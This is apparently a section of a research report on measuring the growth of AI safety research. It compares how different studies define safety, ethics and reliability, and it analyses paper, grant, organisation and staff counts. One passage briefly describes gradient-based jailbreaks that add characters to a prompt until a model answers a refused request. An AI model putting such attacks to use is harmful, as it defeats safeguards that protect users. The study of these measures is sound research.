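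Of the five groups, only ETO counts most research on unwanted bias as safety research. Only the AI Index leaves interpretability out of its safety heading, although interpretability is the largest safety subject in both the tracker and Silva and Oduro's study.

The AI Index also has no keyword for alignment, the least disputed part of the field, so a paper on aligning a chatbot enters the "security and safety" count only if it contains a listed term, such as "safety" or "red teaming". Fraud detection and cybersecurity are on the list. Stanford HAI had people check the papers found through the most ambiguous keywords, such as "bias", and had a language model check the rest. Some of the divisions between categories look accidental. For example, "audits" is a security keyword, while "audit" and "auditing" are transparency keywords.

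Roytburg and Miller's keyword lists overlap in a similar way. "AI transparency" is a safety keyword and "transparency" is an ethics keyword, so an abstract containing "AI transparency" presumably matches both lists and makes the paper "mixed". Roytburg and Miller acknowledge that dividing the two fields differently could change the numbers.

Classifications can also put the same technique in different categories. Machine unlearning makes a trained model lose particular information. Stanford HAI lists it under privacy, where the obvious use is deleting personal data. Silva and Oduro have a safety group called "capability control and unlearning", where the aim would be to remove a dangerous ability.

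Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found the same pattern in work on explaining models. Ethics researchers mostly want explanations so that someone can be held to account when a system fails, while safety researchers want to prevent the failure. Both groups use autoencoders, networks that learn to re-encode data. Ethics researchers use them to understand bias in a model, and safety researchers use them to find concepts that people can recognise. Sorting papers by technique would put this work in one category, while sorting by purpose would split it.

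Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh sorted papers by where they came from, which avoided the problem. That works for comparing two communities, but it would be a poor way to measure either subject. In Silva and Oduro's count, for example, about 66% of ethics papers appeared at general machine learning and language conferences.

### The same papers under two definitions

Two groups' totals can differ because of their definitions or the collections they searched, so isolating the effect of the definition requires both groups to classify the same papers. In an appendix, Silva and Oduro matched titles from their corpus with the papers that Roytburg and Miller had kept, and found 4,317 in common.

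| Roytburg and Miller's label | Papers | Safety | Reliability | General machine learning | Ethics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 1,882 | 27.3% | 31.0% | 32.1% | 9.6% |
| Explainability | 344 | 19.2% | 44.5% | 18.0% | 18.3% |
| Ethics | 2,091 | 4.7% | 4.5% | 9.6% | 81.1% |

The four columns on the right show how Silva and Oduro classified the same papers. The two groups largely agree about ethics, but they agree on only about 514 of the 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller call safety. Even that figure is high, because it comes from Silva and Oduro's first stage, when their model kept doubtful cases. The second stage rejected 31% of all safety candidates. If it rejected these 514 at the same rate, about 350 would remain, or 19% of the 1,882.

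The difference in rules directly explains the 31% classified as reliability. Roytburg and Miller's definition of safety includes robustness, methods for estimating a model's uncertainty, and formal verification (proving mathematically that a system stays within set limits). Silva and Oduro classify much of this work as reliability when it concerns narrow systems.

The 32% that went to general machine learning are harder to explain. Silva and Oduro say these papers use safety vocabulary in another sense, and give conservative reinforcement learning as an example. A system trained this way avoids actions that its training data doesn't cover well. This could stop a robot from trying something dangerous, but researchers also use the method to get better results from limited data, and an abstract may not show which purpose they had in mind.

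The size of the disagreement depends heavily on the conference. Silva and Oduro put 96.6% of Roytburg and Miller's papers from FAccT, an ethics conference, into either ethics or safety, but 37.3% of those from NeurIPS, a general machine learning conference. The definition therefore matters most at the conferences that publish most of the safety research.

Roytburg and Miller's collection seems to omit more than half of the 2020 to 2024 papers in Silva and Oduro's count, even though its definition is broader. The percentages in the table imply that Silva and Oduro's first stage labelled about 678 of the shared papers as safety. That stage labelled roughly 1,500 papers from 2020 to 2024 as safety, an estimate made by subtracting their approximate 2025 figure from the total of 3,172. Even if all 678 shared papers dated from those years, they would make up fewer than half of the 1,500.

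Failed title matches could explain some of the gap. Roytburg and Miller's keyword search probably explains more. Their definition was broad, but their language model received only papers containing at least one of the listed phrases.

### Adding ethics to the total

Silva and Oduro's yearly figures show how much a broader definition changes measured growth. They assigned each paper to a single class, so the safety and ethics papers can be added without double counting. The conferences accepted 6,946 papers in 2020 and 20,160 in 2025.

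| What counts | 2020 | 2025 | Growth in papers | Growth in share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 34 (0.5%) | 1,282 (6.4%) | 38-fold | 13-fold |
| Ethics | 318 (4.6%) | 1,213 (6.0%) | 3.8-fold | 1.3-fold |
| Safety and ethics | 352 (5.1%) | 2,495 (12.4%) | 7.1-fold | 2.4-fold |
| Safety and fairness (approximate) | 161 (2.3%) | 1,767 (8.8%) | 11-fold | 3.8-fold |

Adding ethics nearly doubles the size of the field in 2025 and cuts the growth in its share from 13-fold to 2.4-fold. The reason is that the growth of a combined category is an average of the growth of its parts, weighted by their size at the start. Safety papers made up only 9.7% of the combined total in 2020 (34 of 352), so

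0.097 × 13.0 + 0.903 × 1.31 ≈ 2.4.

The fast-growing safety share has little weight in the combined growth rate because it was so small in 2020. In percentage points, however, the combined share rose more, by 7.3 points compared with 5.9 for the safety share. The same data could therefore support a report that the field grew 13-fold, based on the safety share, or 2.4-fold, based on the combined share.

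The bottom row of the table is closer to ETO's rules, which include unwanted bias but leave out most privacy research. Silva and Oduro report that fairness stayed near 40% of ethics papers, so the row adds 40% of the ethics count to safety in each year. It still leaves out reliability, which ETO would mostly include. Silva and Oduro suggest that readers who prefer a broad definition add the paper's reliability class, but the paper has no yearly totals for it. If reliability had stayed at 5% of accepted papers throughout (an invented figure), the combined share of safety, ethics and reliability would have risen from 10.1% to 17.4%, only 1.7-fold.

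Growth in a broad total is less sensitive to counting errors in the early years. If the count missed ten safety papers in 2020, adding them would greatly reduce the growth of safety papers alone, but would lower growth in the combined total only from 7.1-fold to 6.9-fold.

A count that includes ethics papers depends more on the choice of conferences than a count of safety papers alone. Leaving out the three ethics conferences would remove 404 of the 2,495 safety and ethics papers in 2025 (16%), but only 27 of the 1,282 safety papers (2%).

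### Image classifiers and language models

Silva and Oduro class attacks on narrow image models as reliability research and attacks on language models as safety research. Their count of safety papers could therefore grow without any new kind of research, if researchers moved from attacking image models to attacking language models.

Attacks on image classifiers and attacks on language models can be very similar. An attacker with access to the internals of an image classifier can calculate how each pixel affects the answer, then change the pixels slightly to make a mistake more likely. With a language model, the attacker can use related calculations to choose characters to add to a prompt until the model answers a request it would normally refuse. A research group could therefore move from one to the other while keeping its methods, staff and perhaps much of its code.

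There is a reasonable case for the rule. Silva and Oduro wanted to measure research on highly capable systems, and they kept reliability separate so that ordinary technical improvements wouldn't count as progress on safety. A language model that answers any request may give help that an image classifier can't. But under this rule, their count can rise either because more people are working on safety or because the same people are working on newer models.

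Their published totals limit how much of the increase the rule can explain. Red-teaming and adversarial robustness account for 549 of the 2,182 safety papers. Even if all 549 appeared in 2025, removing them would leave 733 safety papers that year, or 3.6% of accepted papers. That share is more than seven times the 2020 figure of 0.5% (34 papers). The rule may therefore account for a substantial part of the 13-fold increase, but most of the added papers are on other subjects, such as interpretability and alignment training.

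Putting image attacks into the safety count would reduce the growth further by raising the starting figure. The AI Index gives some idea of the difference, because its keywords include "adversarial attack" for any kind of model. For 2020, it found 168 security and safety papers at six conferences, about five times as many as Silva and Oduro found at the eight of their ten conferences held that year. For 2025, it found 641, half as many as they did. The Index thus shows less than fourfold growth, compared with 38-fold in Silva and Oduro. Their methods differ in other ways too, but including an older subject that was already large in 2020 and lacking keywords for newer ones would both lower the Index's growth figure.

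Silva and Oduro's criteria for safety research vary by subject. They count interpretability research as safety, even on toy models (very small models built for study), if it gives general insight into how models represent information or reason. They don't count a study of how to fool a large image classifier. In privacy research, they classify training a model not to reveal personal data as ethics, but they classify attacking a language model to make it reveal that data as safety.

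### The case for a broad definition

*AI Safety for Everyone* argues that treating safety as mainly a matter of existential risk (threats to humanity's survival) may exclude people who work on safety for other reasons, mislead the public about what the field does, and turn people who doubt those risks against safety measures in general. It compares AI safety with the safety of aircraft, medicines and computer networks, where engineers deal with ordinary failures as well as disasters.

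The review supporting this argument covered 383 papers, mostly peer-reviewed, from a search completed in November 2023. The largest of its eight groups dealt with noise and outliers, such as wrongly labelled training data or inputs unlike those a model was trained on. The smallest, with far fewer papers, dealt with undesirable behaviour by a system. Many of the methods came from ordinary machine learning, including random forests, which combine the predictions of many simple decision trees.

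The review found a large body of work that fits a broad definition of safety, but it can't show that the definition is right. The reviewers searched for words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align" alongside terms for AI, so the search was bound to find research on robustness. They then kept only papers whose stated motivation included a clear need for safe AI. That makes the result stronger than a simple keyword count, since the researchers who wrote those papers apparently saw their work as contributing to safety.

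Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson argued for a broad definition of safety on different grounds in *AI safety on whose terms?*, a 2023 editorial in *Science*. They called for a "sociotechnical" approach, which considers the people and institutions around a system as well as the system itself. On this view, a technically sound model could still be unsafe because of who controls it or how an organisation uses it. Such work is difficult to count, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh left sociotechnical safety out of their comparison because they found it unclear what the term covers in practice and how it differs from existing safety research.

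Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found some evidence that the border between safety and ethics research is moving. They turned each title and abstract into a list of numbers representing its meaning and compared the two fields year by year. Safety papers became more similar to the average ethics paper, while ethics papers did not move towards safety in the same way. They warn that AI writing tools may have made all scientific prose more alike. Silva and Oduro found no such movement in the harms that safety papers discuss. About 11% of safety abstracts mentioned harm to people or social groups in both 2020–2022 and 2023–2025. The two results may differ because Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh included preprints and governance papers from safety organisations, while Silva and Oduro looked only at conferences.

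### The case for reserving the word

Some people use "safety" only for severe risks because they think those risks should come first. Silva and Oduro quote two of them from 2023. Max Tegmark, a founder of the Future of Life Institute, said that other problems would no longer matter if everyone were extinct. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that digital intelligence replacing humans was a more serious threat than bias and discrimination.

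Both arguments are about priorities rather than the definition of safety, so someone could accept them and still count discrimination as a safety problem, just as aviation safety includes minor injuries as well as crashes.

A better argument for a narrow count is that a broad one can hide how few papers some subjects get. The 28 papers on control, scheming, dangerous-capability tests and biological risk are 1.3% of Silva and Oduro's safety papers but 0.4% of safety and ethics papers combined. The broad total could double without any new papers on these subjects. The narrow count has the same weakness, because the number of papers on interpretability and alignment training can grow while the numbers on other subjects stay small.

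One practical objection to combining the fields, which Roytburg and Miller call the scoping argument, is that engineers may find it hard to turn demands for justice or inclusion into specific changes to a model. The distraction argument, from the other side, is that attention to unlikely catastrophes takes money and talent away from people whom AI already harms. Roytburg and Miller reject the choice between the two sides and want shared tests, for example of whether a model can resist jailbreaks and treat groups fairly at the same time. A paper presenting such a test would be hard to classify in any count that allows only one class per paper.

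A still narrower definition would include only research that reduces existential risk. The tracker's makers considered scoring papers on this, but found that language models judged it poorly and that people could disagree. No one has yet shown that such a count would be reliable.

### Whose harm the definition leaves out

Silva and Oduro use the narrow definition of safety to criticise it. They argue that a field claiming to protect humanity defines its scope to exclude racial harm, particularly harm to Black people. They draw on the philosopher Sylvia Wynter, who holds that Western thought has treated the wealthy white man as if he represented all human beings.

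Under their definitions, most research on social bias counts as ethics, so they also looked for evidence that doesn't depend on the class labels. Some of the 254 papers focused on race found that safety measures themselves caused harm. For example, filters for toxic language can work badly for speakers of African American English. The researchers who found these harms still presented their findings as ethics.

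That example is the strongest part of the case because it concerns a fault in a safety tool. A filter that blocks harmless messages from one group is malfunctioning, which ETO's definition would count as a safety problem. The wider pattern could also reflect a division of labour. The number of papers focused on race grew from 17 in 2020 to 69 in 2025 and stayed at 5–7% of ethics research.

Silva and Oduro argue that the "safety" label has consequences. AI companies publish frameworks listing the dangerous abilities that will trigger extra safeguards. Most cover weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and set no threshold for discrimination. Silva and Oduro name two exceptions. NVIDIA includes unlawful discrimination at scale, which leads to review by an ethics committee, and Cohere includes discriminatory results in ordinary use. If these frameworks shape which tests companies build and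 which research receives funding, topics outside the definition may get fewer tests and less funding. Silva and Oduro's paper counts are consistent with this, but they don't trace any company's decisions or funder's grants.

Silva and Oduro also warn against absorbing research on race into AI safety on the field's existing terms, and they do not propose simply reclassifying it as safety research. Relabelling the 254 papers would change the totals, but it would not change how anyone tests a model.

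### Choosing a definition

A funder who wants to know how much research addresses severe risks from advanced AI needs the narrow definition and a breakdown by subject. The total alone would be misleading because most of the research counted is on interpretability, red-teaming and alignment training. ETO's definition is more useful to a hospital choosing software to read X-rays. Its staff need to know whether the software will work on new patients and treat different groups of patients equally, and much of the relevant research concerns specialized image models that Silva and Oduro leave out.

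The best measure of the total effort to prevent harm from AI would combine papers on safety, ethics and reliability, counting each paper once. Adding up the four headings of the AI Index would count some papers more than once, because a paper can appear under several headings. In 2025 the headings added up to 1,756, but the Index counted only 1,521 separate papers.

A study that measures growth across the release of ChatGPT must treat similar work the same way before and after it. For example, it should count attacks on both image models and language models, or neither. ETO's definition does this, though its classifier may miss papers that use newer vocabulary. For Silva and Oduro's data, a second series that includes reliability would show how much excluding it changes the result.

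Neither a safety total nor an ethics total shows how many papers study racial harm, so that question needs its own measure. Silva and Oduro had their model record how each paper treats race separately from the paper's class, so anyone can count papers on racial harm under either definition.

Publishing each paper's label is more useful than arguing for one total. The tracker's classification files and scripts are public, so readers can add reliability or ethics papers to the safety count at three conferences and recalculate the growth.

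## Counts of grants, research groups and researchers

Papers come late in a research project, after the funding and staff are in place. Counts of grants, research groups and researchers can therefore help to check whether the growth in safety papers reflects more effort. These counts have their own weakness, because most of them rely on the title of a grant, the name of a laboratory or the label on a researcher's profile.

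### Searching grant titles and abstracts

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) provides about a fifth of the federal money that American universities receive for basic research. Its online database covers more than 500,000 awards, some dating from 1952. A search of titles and abstracts shows how many projects had certain words in their descriptions when NSF agreed to fund them, and how much money NSF committed to them, but not what the researchers went on to do.

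Grant counts depend on the search terms, even for AI as a whole. *Mapping the co-evolution of artificial intelligence, robotics, and the internet of things* (2020) found 1,075 awards active between 1998 and 2017 that contained the phrase "artificial intelligence". A later search with nine terms, including "machine learning" and "computer vision", returned about 1,000 awards a year from NSF's computing directorate alone, although many had little to do with AI.

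Nobody appears to have published a yearly count of AI grant titles containing "safety", "trustworthy", "robust" or "alignment". The closest study is the one behind that second search, the Federation of American Scientists' *Trust Issues*. Human readers went through the titles and abstracts of 100 randomly selected awards from each fiscal year from 2018 to 2022, removed the awards that weren't about AI, and sorted the rest by their main aim.

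| Main aim | Share of the directorate's AI money | Change, 2018–2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness and safety | About 6% | No clear trend |
| Interpretability and explainability | About 2% | No substantial growth |
| Fairness | About 2% | No clear trend |
| Privacy | Under 1% in 2018, 5–6% in 2022 | Rose from around 2020 |
| All four | Usually 10–15% | No clear trend |

Including projects with only a partial focus on these subjects raised the total to about 18%.

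The samples were too small to rule out growth. If 60 of a year's 100 awards were about AI (a hypothetical figure) and 12% of those were on the four subjects, the estimate for that year would rest on about seven awards. Chance could then move it by eight percentage points in either direction. The figures also stop in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT's release, so they can serve only as a baseline. Someone could sort a sample of later awards by the same rules, but no one seems to have done so.

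Many abstracts described plans to recruit researchers from underrepresented groups. A keyword search would have counted these plans as research on fairness, but the Federation of American Scientists read the abstracts and excluded them. NSF has since dropped its requirement for such plans from its main computing call, *Future Computing Research (Future CoRe)*, so a search for words about inclusion might now find fewer computing grants even if the amount of fairness research stayed the same.

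### A programme with "safe" in its name

Grant titles can take a word from the funding call. In February 2023, three months after ChatGPT's release, NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) invited proposals for research on making machine learning systems safe. The deadlines were 26 May 2023 and 16 January 2024. NSF planned to spend $10 million in each of two fiscal years on about nine awards a year, worth up to $1.5 million each. Open Philanthropy contributed $5 million for NSF to distribute, so adding Open Philanthropy's grants to NSF's would count that money twice.

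NSF later announced $10.9 million for 11 projects. All 11 titles contain "safe" or "safety", and none contains "robust", "trustworthy" or "alignment". A search that also required "AI" in the title would find only two, and one that accepted either "AI" or "reinforcement learning" would find five. The other six mostly use the programme's terms, such as "learning-enabled systems".

Counting database records could also inflate the total. Six of the 11 projects involve more than one university, and the call allowed partners to apply separately. If every partner received its own award, the 11 projects would produce 18 records, and a rise in collaboration would look like a rise in safety research.

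Most of the projects concern robots, vehicles, power systems or general methods for controlling machines that learn. Two are explicitly about generative AI: one at Harvard, and one at UCLA and the University of Illinois on checking its output. The call covered robustness to rare events and, in some cases, inspecting a model's internal workings. It excluded research on defending systems against attackers, which Silva and Oduro count as safety research when the system is a language model.

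The programme was small compared with the rest of NSF's AI funding. GovCIO's *NSF Funded 500 New AI Programs in 2023 With More to Come* put NSF's AI funding at over $800 million in fiscal year 2023, with about 500 new projects, so 11 projects would be about 2% of a year's new projects. They could still greatly increase a count of titles containing "safe", since few earlier titles may have used the word. NSF has archived the call. Unless other programmes use the same language, the number of such titles will probably fall, even if researchers continue the work.

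Some applicants may have started new research for the programme, while others may have relabelled work already under way, and the titles alone can't show which. The programme gave an engineer who called a project "robust control" in 2021 a good reason to call the next one "safe learning" in 2023.

### Grant wording after 2025

In early 2025, staff at the US National Science Foundation (NSF) reviewed awards containing words from a list that included "bias", "women" and "female", according to *What is Happening at NSF?* (2025) by FABBS, a federation of behavioural science societies. *Science under Threat?*, a 2026 economics study, cites news reports that the list closely followed one in an October 2024 Senate committee report. Because "bias" also has technical meanings, the list could flag projects unrelated to diversity programmes.

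By late April, NSF had cancelled more than 400 active awards, according to The New York Times' *National Science Foundation Terminates Hundreds of Active Research Awards* (2025). One researcher received no detailed explanation and suspected that her award was cancelled because her abstract contained the word "misinformation".

Researchers have responded by changing the wording of their proposals. An analysis in Government Executive's *At the National Science Foundation, 'climate change' is disappearing from proposals* (2026) found that NSF grants mentioning "climate change" fell from 889 in 2023 to 148 in 2025. The article calls this a 77% fall, but these figures work out to 83%. Mentions of "extreme weather" rose over the same period, and the state climatologist of Illinois said he had switched to similar terms in his own proposals. NSF also approved fewer climate grants, so the fall reflects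 both reduced funding and changed wording.

NSF's total number of awards also fell. AAU, an association of research universities, cites a count of about 8,650 in fiscal year 2025, the fewest since 1985, compared with an average of 11,380 over the previous four years. A count of safety grants could therefore drop by about a quarter because NSF made fewer awards overall. Filtering the search by division might cause further breaks in the count over time, because NSF reorganised its computing directorate after an announcement in December 2025.

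The clearest evidence that wording can change a count comes from medicine. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) uses software to sort its grants by subject, based on their text. In 2025, it told staff to have language about diversity, equity and inclusion removed from grants that didn't support such activities. In *Still funded, no longer counted*, Xie, Zhang and Wang (2026) followed continuing projects that had been in the minority health category the year before. Of the projects with unchanged summaries, 99.4% stayed in the category. Only 15.7% stayed when the new summary no longer named a racial or ethnic population, although NIH continued to fund the projects.

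Xie and colleagues could show this because they compared two versions of the same grants, but they couldn't establish whether the research itself had changed. Reviewers read the old and new summaries of 70 projects that no longer named a particular population, and found that 49 had also revised their aims concerning that population.

Some researchers may change their wording without being ordered to. BMJ Group's *Diversity language in US medical research agency grants declined 25% since 2024* describes a study of 17,701 new NIH grants in which the rate of diversity-related words halved between October and November 2024, before the new administration took office. *Science under Threat?* found signs of self-censorship in economics papers that acknowledged no federal funding.

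No similar study of AI grants seems to exist. Grants on unwanted bias are the most obvious to watch, since "bias" was on NSF's list. If applicants began to describe the same work as making models "reliable for all users", the count of fairness grants would fall and the count of reliability grants would rise. A count that included both would not show the switch, but a keyword search might still miss the new phrase.

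### New organisations

The genealogy of AI safety research that supplied the arXiv keyword counts also lists 24 organisations founded in 2024, the most in any year, and 7 founded in 2025. Its compiler warns that recent years were searched much more thoroughly than earlier ones, so part of the 2024 peak is due to this difference.

The compiler took the figures for new organisations from an analysis of the field's growth, apparently Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025). Counting the organisations in McAleese's lists by founding year gives much the same figures.

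| Year founded | Technical organisations | Policy, advocacy and other non-technical organisations |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 9 | 2 |
| 2022 | 14 | 4 |
| 2023 | 10 | 7 |
| 2024 | 15 | 11 |
| 2025 | 5 | 2 |

Together the lists have 26 entries for 2024 and 7 for 2025. These figures are similar to the genealogy's, but the match isn't independent confirmation if either source took names from the other. McAleese compiled the lists by September 2025, and new organisations often take time to attract notice. Both facts would help to explain the apparent drop in 2025.

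Lists compiled from organisations that exist today tend to miss those that opened and soon closed, which makes the early years look less active than they were. For example, *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, McAleese's earlier study, includes Encultured AI among the new technical organisations of 2022, but the organisation doesn't appear in the 2025 list.

The number of organisations founded is also a poor measure of the number of people working in them. The 15 technical organisations founded in 2024 had 83 staff in total, 44 of them at two interpretability organisations, Goodfire and Transluce. The median organisation had three. The UK government's AI Security Institute, which counts as one organisation founded in 2023, had 50 technical staff.

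Searching for organisations with "safety" in their names would miss most of them. Only 5 of the 69 entries in McAleese's technical list have the word in their names, and none of the 15 from 2024 does. The genealogy's compiler nevertheless sees the word disappearing from the field, and cites the British and American government institutes that dropped it in 2025. The American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The compiler also cites Open Philanthropy's renaming as Coefficient Giving, but the old name never included "safety".

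### New, renamed or changed

There appears to be no list or systematic count of university laboratories that study AI safety. A useful count would need to distinguish laboratories that opened to study the subject, those that added "safety" to their names, and those that moved into the subject without changing their names.

| Code | Test | Evidence to check |
|---|---|---|
| New | Most members did not come from one existing group | First staff list, founding announcement, members' earlier affiliations |
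| Renamed | The leader and most members stayed, but the name changed | Archived web pages from before and after |
| Same name, new subject | The name stayed, but safety became a much larger part of the work | Papers and grants from two or three years on each side of the change |

"Most" and "much larger" need thresholds, such as half the members and half the papers. Any threshold is somewhat arbitrary, but it should stay the same for every group and year. Two people could code a sample separately and report their agreement as kappa, as they would when labelling papers.

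The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest organisations in the field, moved from technical research to policy and communications in 2024. McAleese's lists show this as a technical MIRI closing and a non-technical MIRI opening, so anyone counting foundings from them would count an existing organisation as a new one. The genealogy records the move as a change of direction.

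The founding dates don't show whether Sam Bowman's alignment group at New York University was a new team or an existing one with a new name and subject. McAleese's 2022 study included a group led by Bowman at NYU and gave 2020 as a rough guess for when it was founded. The 2025 list has an NYU Alignment Research Group under Bowman, which opened in 2022 and closed in 2024. Old staff lists and publications could settle the question.

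Some groups need two codes, one for a change of name and one for a change of subject. The UK institute kept its place in government when it replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name, so McAleese correctly dates the institute to 2023. The genealogy's compiler argues that the institute's work also shifted towards the risk of AI-driven cyberattacks.

If much of the growth in safety papers came from existing groups that switched from studying image models to studying chatbots, a count of new and renamed groups would miss it.

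### How many people work on safety

McAleese has made the most detailed public estimates of how many people work in the field. The 2022 study estimated that about 300 people worked full-time on technical safety and 100 on governance and other non-technical work. The 2025 analysis raised these figures to about 600 and 500. It also estimated, from curves fitted to data for 2010 to 2025, that the number of technical organisations grew by 24% a year and their staff by 21%.

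The figures are full-time equivalents, so two people working half-time count as one. McAleese looked at each organisation's staff page, LinkedIn and publications, then made what the 2025 analysis calls an intuitive guess. The analysis applied each organisation's present staff number to every year since its founding. Google DeepMind, for example, is counted as having 30 safety staff every year from its founding in 2010 to 2025.

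This method hides all growth inside an organisation. In McAleese's earlier figures, Anthropic had about 15 safety researchers in the 2022 study and 40 in the later one, but the 2025 model gives it 40 from 2021 onwards. One reader recalled at most 30 people working on AI's existential risks in 2015, while the model showed about 50 technical staff for that year. McAleese agreed that the model's figure was too high.

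The 2022 study had instead assumed that each organisation grew steadily from zero, and estimated that staff grew 28% a year. The growth rate after 2022 depends even more on which figures are used.

| Comparison | Technical staff, 2022 | Technical staff, 2025 | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 list, with present staff numbers applied to 2022 | 386 | 604 | 16% |
| 2022 estimate against 2025 list | 277 | 604 | 30% |
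| The same, without the 2022 category "Other" | 197 | 604 | 45% |

The lowest rate leaves out hiring by organisations that already existed in 2022. The other two treat organisations that McAleese first noticed after 2022 as new. The Stanford Center for AI Safety, for example, dates from 2018 and has 20 staff in the later list, but has no entry of its own in the earlier one. The true rate for this set of organisations probably lies between the extremes.

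The non-technical total has a similar problem. The count for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence rose from 4 people in the 2022 study to 25 in the 2025 analysis. The earlier figure came after readers argued that few of the centre's researchers worked on safety, so much of the increase may come from a looser rule about whom to include.

### Why staff and papers grew at different rates

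The combined arXiv count of safety papers grew by an average of 107% a year between 2022 and 2025. Even the highest staff estimate grew less than half as fast. In 2025 there were about six papers for every person on McAleese's technical list, and a typical paper has several authors. Many of the authors must therefore have worked elsewhere.

Academics are the most obvious omission. The 2022 study counted only full-time work on reducing existential risk from AI. It listed a few professors' groups and put other academics in "Other", a category of about 80 people drawn from authors on the Alignment Forum. It would therefore usually have missed university researchers who didn't write there. The 2025 list has no such category. It includes about 15 active university groups with roughly 125 staff, or about a fifth of the total.

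The technical list covers a small part of academic safety research, at least by ETO's broad definition. Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences ranked second and third in ETO's latest count of safety articles, but the list includes no group from either. Its only clearly identified Chinese university group is at Peking University. In *What happened to the only 400 people work in AI safety*, McAleese suspected that safety work in universities had grown faster than staff at new organisations. The paper counts are consistent with this, though they don't show how many academics joined the field.

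Part-time work widens the gap between counts of papers and counts of researchers. A doctoral student might spend most of the year on making language models more efficient and two months on a paper about jailbreaks. The paper counts in full, but a list of full-time safety staff would leave the student out. A professor can also move several students to a new subject within months without hiring anyone.

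Researchers may also have become more productive, especially with AI tools to help with code and writing. The number of papers would also appear to grow faster than the number of researchers if the search terms match the vocabulary of recent papers better than that of older ones. The existing figures aren't enough to determine how much each of these causes contributes to the gap.

In a 2022 study, McAleese modelled posts on the Alignment Forum, found that doubling the number of authors doubled the number of posts, and suggested that papers would follow the same pattern. This result depends on each new group of authors being as productive as the last. It also requires a count of everyone who writes, and the list of organisations leaves some of these people out.

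A count of authors would make a better comparison. It would record how many safety papers each author published and what share of their total output these made up, which would separate specialists from people who wrote a single safety paper. Names would need careful matching, since one person can appear under several spellings and many people share a name.

### Labels that researchers choose

Researchers can list their interests as labels on their Google Scholar profiles, and anyone can search profiles by label. McAleese found about 45 profiles labelled "AI governance" in 2022 and over 300 in 2025. The 2025 analysis treats this as evidence that the field has grown.

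The increase shows that many more researchers want to be associated with AI governance, but not how many started working on it. A law professor who had studied data protection for 20 years could easily add the label and would then count the same as someone who had just taken a full-time job at a governance institute, because the label doesn't measure how much time either person spends on the subject.

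Some of the growth could also come from existing researchers creating profiles. People who leave the subject may never remove the label, so the total can keep rising after new work slows. But the count misses people who have no profile or who use a label such as "technology policy" instead.

The labels also overlap with the staff estimates. Of the 45 people in 2022, McAleese found only about eight who didn't work at an organisation already on the list. Adding all 45 to the staff total would have counted most of them twice. The 2025 analysis doesn't repeat this check for the 300 later profiles, so it is unclear how many belong to people the staff count missed.

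## Whether the growth is new work, a new subject or a new label

The number of safety papers can rise for four reasons. Conferences may accept more AI papers of every kind. Researchers may switch to language models, where many safety questions arise. They may start to call their existing work safety research. And they may take up safety problems they weren't working on before. These reasons overlap. A group that used to attack image classifiers might now attack chatbots, call the work safety research, and find a weakness nobody knew about.

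### Larger conferences

The 2026 tracker of papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS allows a simple first split.

| | 2022 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety papers | 48 | 744 | 15.5-fold |
| Accepted papers | 4,998 | 12,249 | 2.45-fold |
| Safety's share | 0.96% | 6.07% | 6.32-fold |

Safety papers grew about 15.5-fold because the three conferences accepted 2.45 times as many papers overall and safety's share of them rose 6.32-fold (2.45 × 6.32 ≈ 15.5). If that share had stayed at 0.96%, the conferences would have accepted about 118 safety papers in 2025, so their expansion alone would have added 70 of the 696 extra papers. The rise in share would have added 256 if the conferences had stayed at their 2022 size. The other 370 or so result from the two changes combined and can't be attributed to either one alone. Larger conferences account for between 10% and 63% of the increase, depending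 on how those 370 are divided.

### Dividing by language-model papers

Much current safety research, such as work on jailbreaking, requires a language model. A researcher who moves to language models therefore becomes more likely to write a safety paper, even without caring more about safety than before. Dividing the number of safety papers by the number of language-model papers adjusts for this.

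ETO counts more than 130,000 English-language articles on large language models from 2019 to 2024, with growth of 886%, or nearly tenfold. The tracker's safety count rose 41-fold over the same years, but it started from nine papers and covers only three conferences, so the two growth figures are hard to compare.

*Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) is a closer match. It covers the tracker's three conferences plus ACL (language processing) and CVPR (computer vision). Khanbayov and Kurban used a program to extract keywords from each paper, then counted the papers whose keywords contained "language model".

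| | 2022 | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety papers, three conferences | 48 | 101 | 744 |
| Language-model papers, five conferences | Under 340 | 944 | 3,720 |
| Safety papers per 100 language-model papers | Over 14 | 10.7 | 20.0 |

Language-model papers increased at least 10.9-fold between 2022 and 2025, so the ratio of safety papers to language-model papers rose at most 1.4-fold. The ratio fell in 2023, when safety papers doubled but language-model papers nearly tripled or grew even more. From 2023 to 2025, safety papers grew faster than language-model papers, and the ratio almost doubled.

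These counts allow a rough division of the 696 added papers.

| Comparison | Added safety papers |
|---|---|
| Safety keeps pace with the conferences | 70 |
| Safety also keeps pace with language-model papers | At least 407 more |
| Remainder | At most 219 |

The middle row shows only how many papers to expect if safety research had stayed the same size relative to language-model research. It doesn't measure relabelling, because a paper on stopping chatbots from giving bomb-making instructions is new safety work even if nobody would have written it without chatbots.

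The remainder is probably too small, because the label "language model" also spread. Khanbayov and Kurban found the topic "large language models" in only 5 ACL papers in 2022 and in 447 in 2025. But *What We Talk About When We Talk About LMs* (2024) found that 407 of 700 ACL papers in 2022 (58%) mentioned at least one language model from a list, so that share could not even double afterwards. Many authors were using language models before they made them the stated topic of a paper. A count less sensitive to wording would show slower growth in language-model research and leave more of the growth in safety research to explain.

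All accepted papers are the better denominator for measuring how much of AI research concerns safety, while language-model papers are better for finding out whether people who study language models give more of their attention to safety than they used to.

### Researchers who changed subject

Many researchers moved to language models. In *Topics, Authors, and Institutions in Large Language Model Research*, Movva, Balachandar and colleagues (2023) analyzed 16,979 arXiv papers on the subject, comparing those from 2023 with those from 2018 to 2022. They found that half of the first authors in 2023 came from parts of computer science outside language processing. Language-model submissions to arXiv's "Computers and Society" category grew 20-fold.

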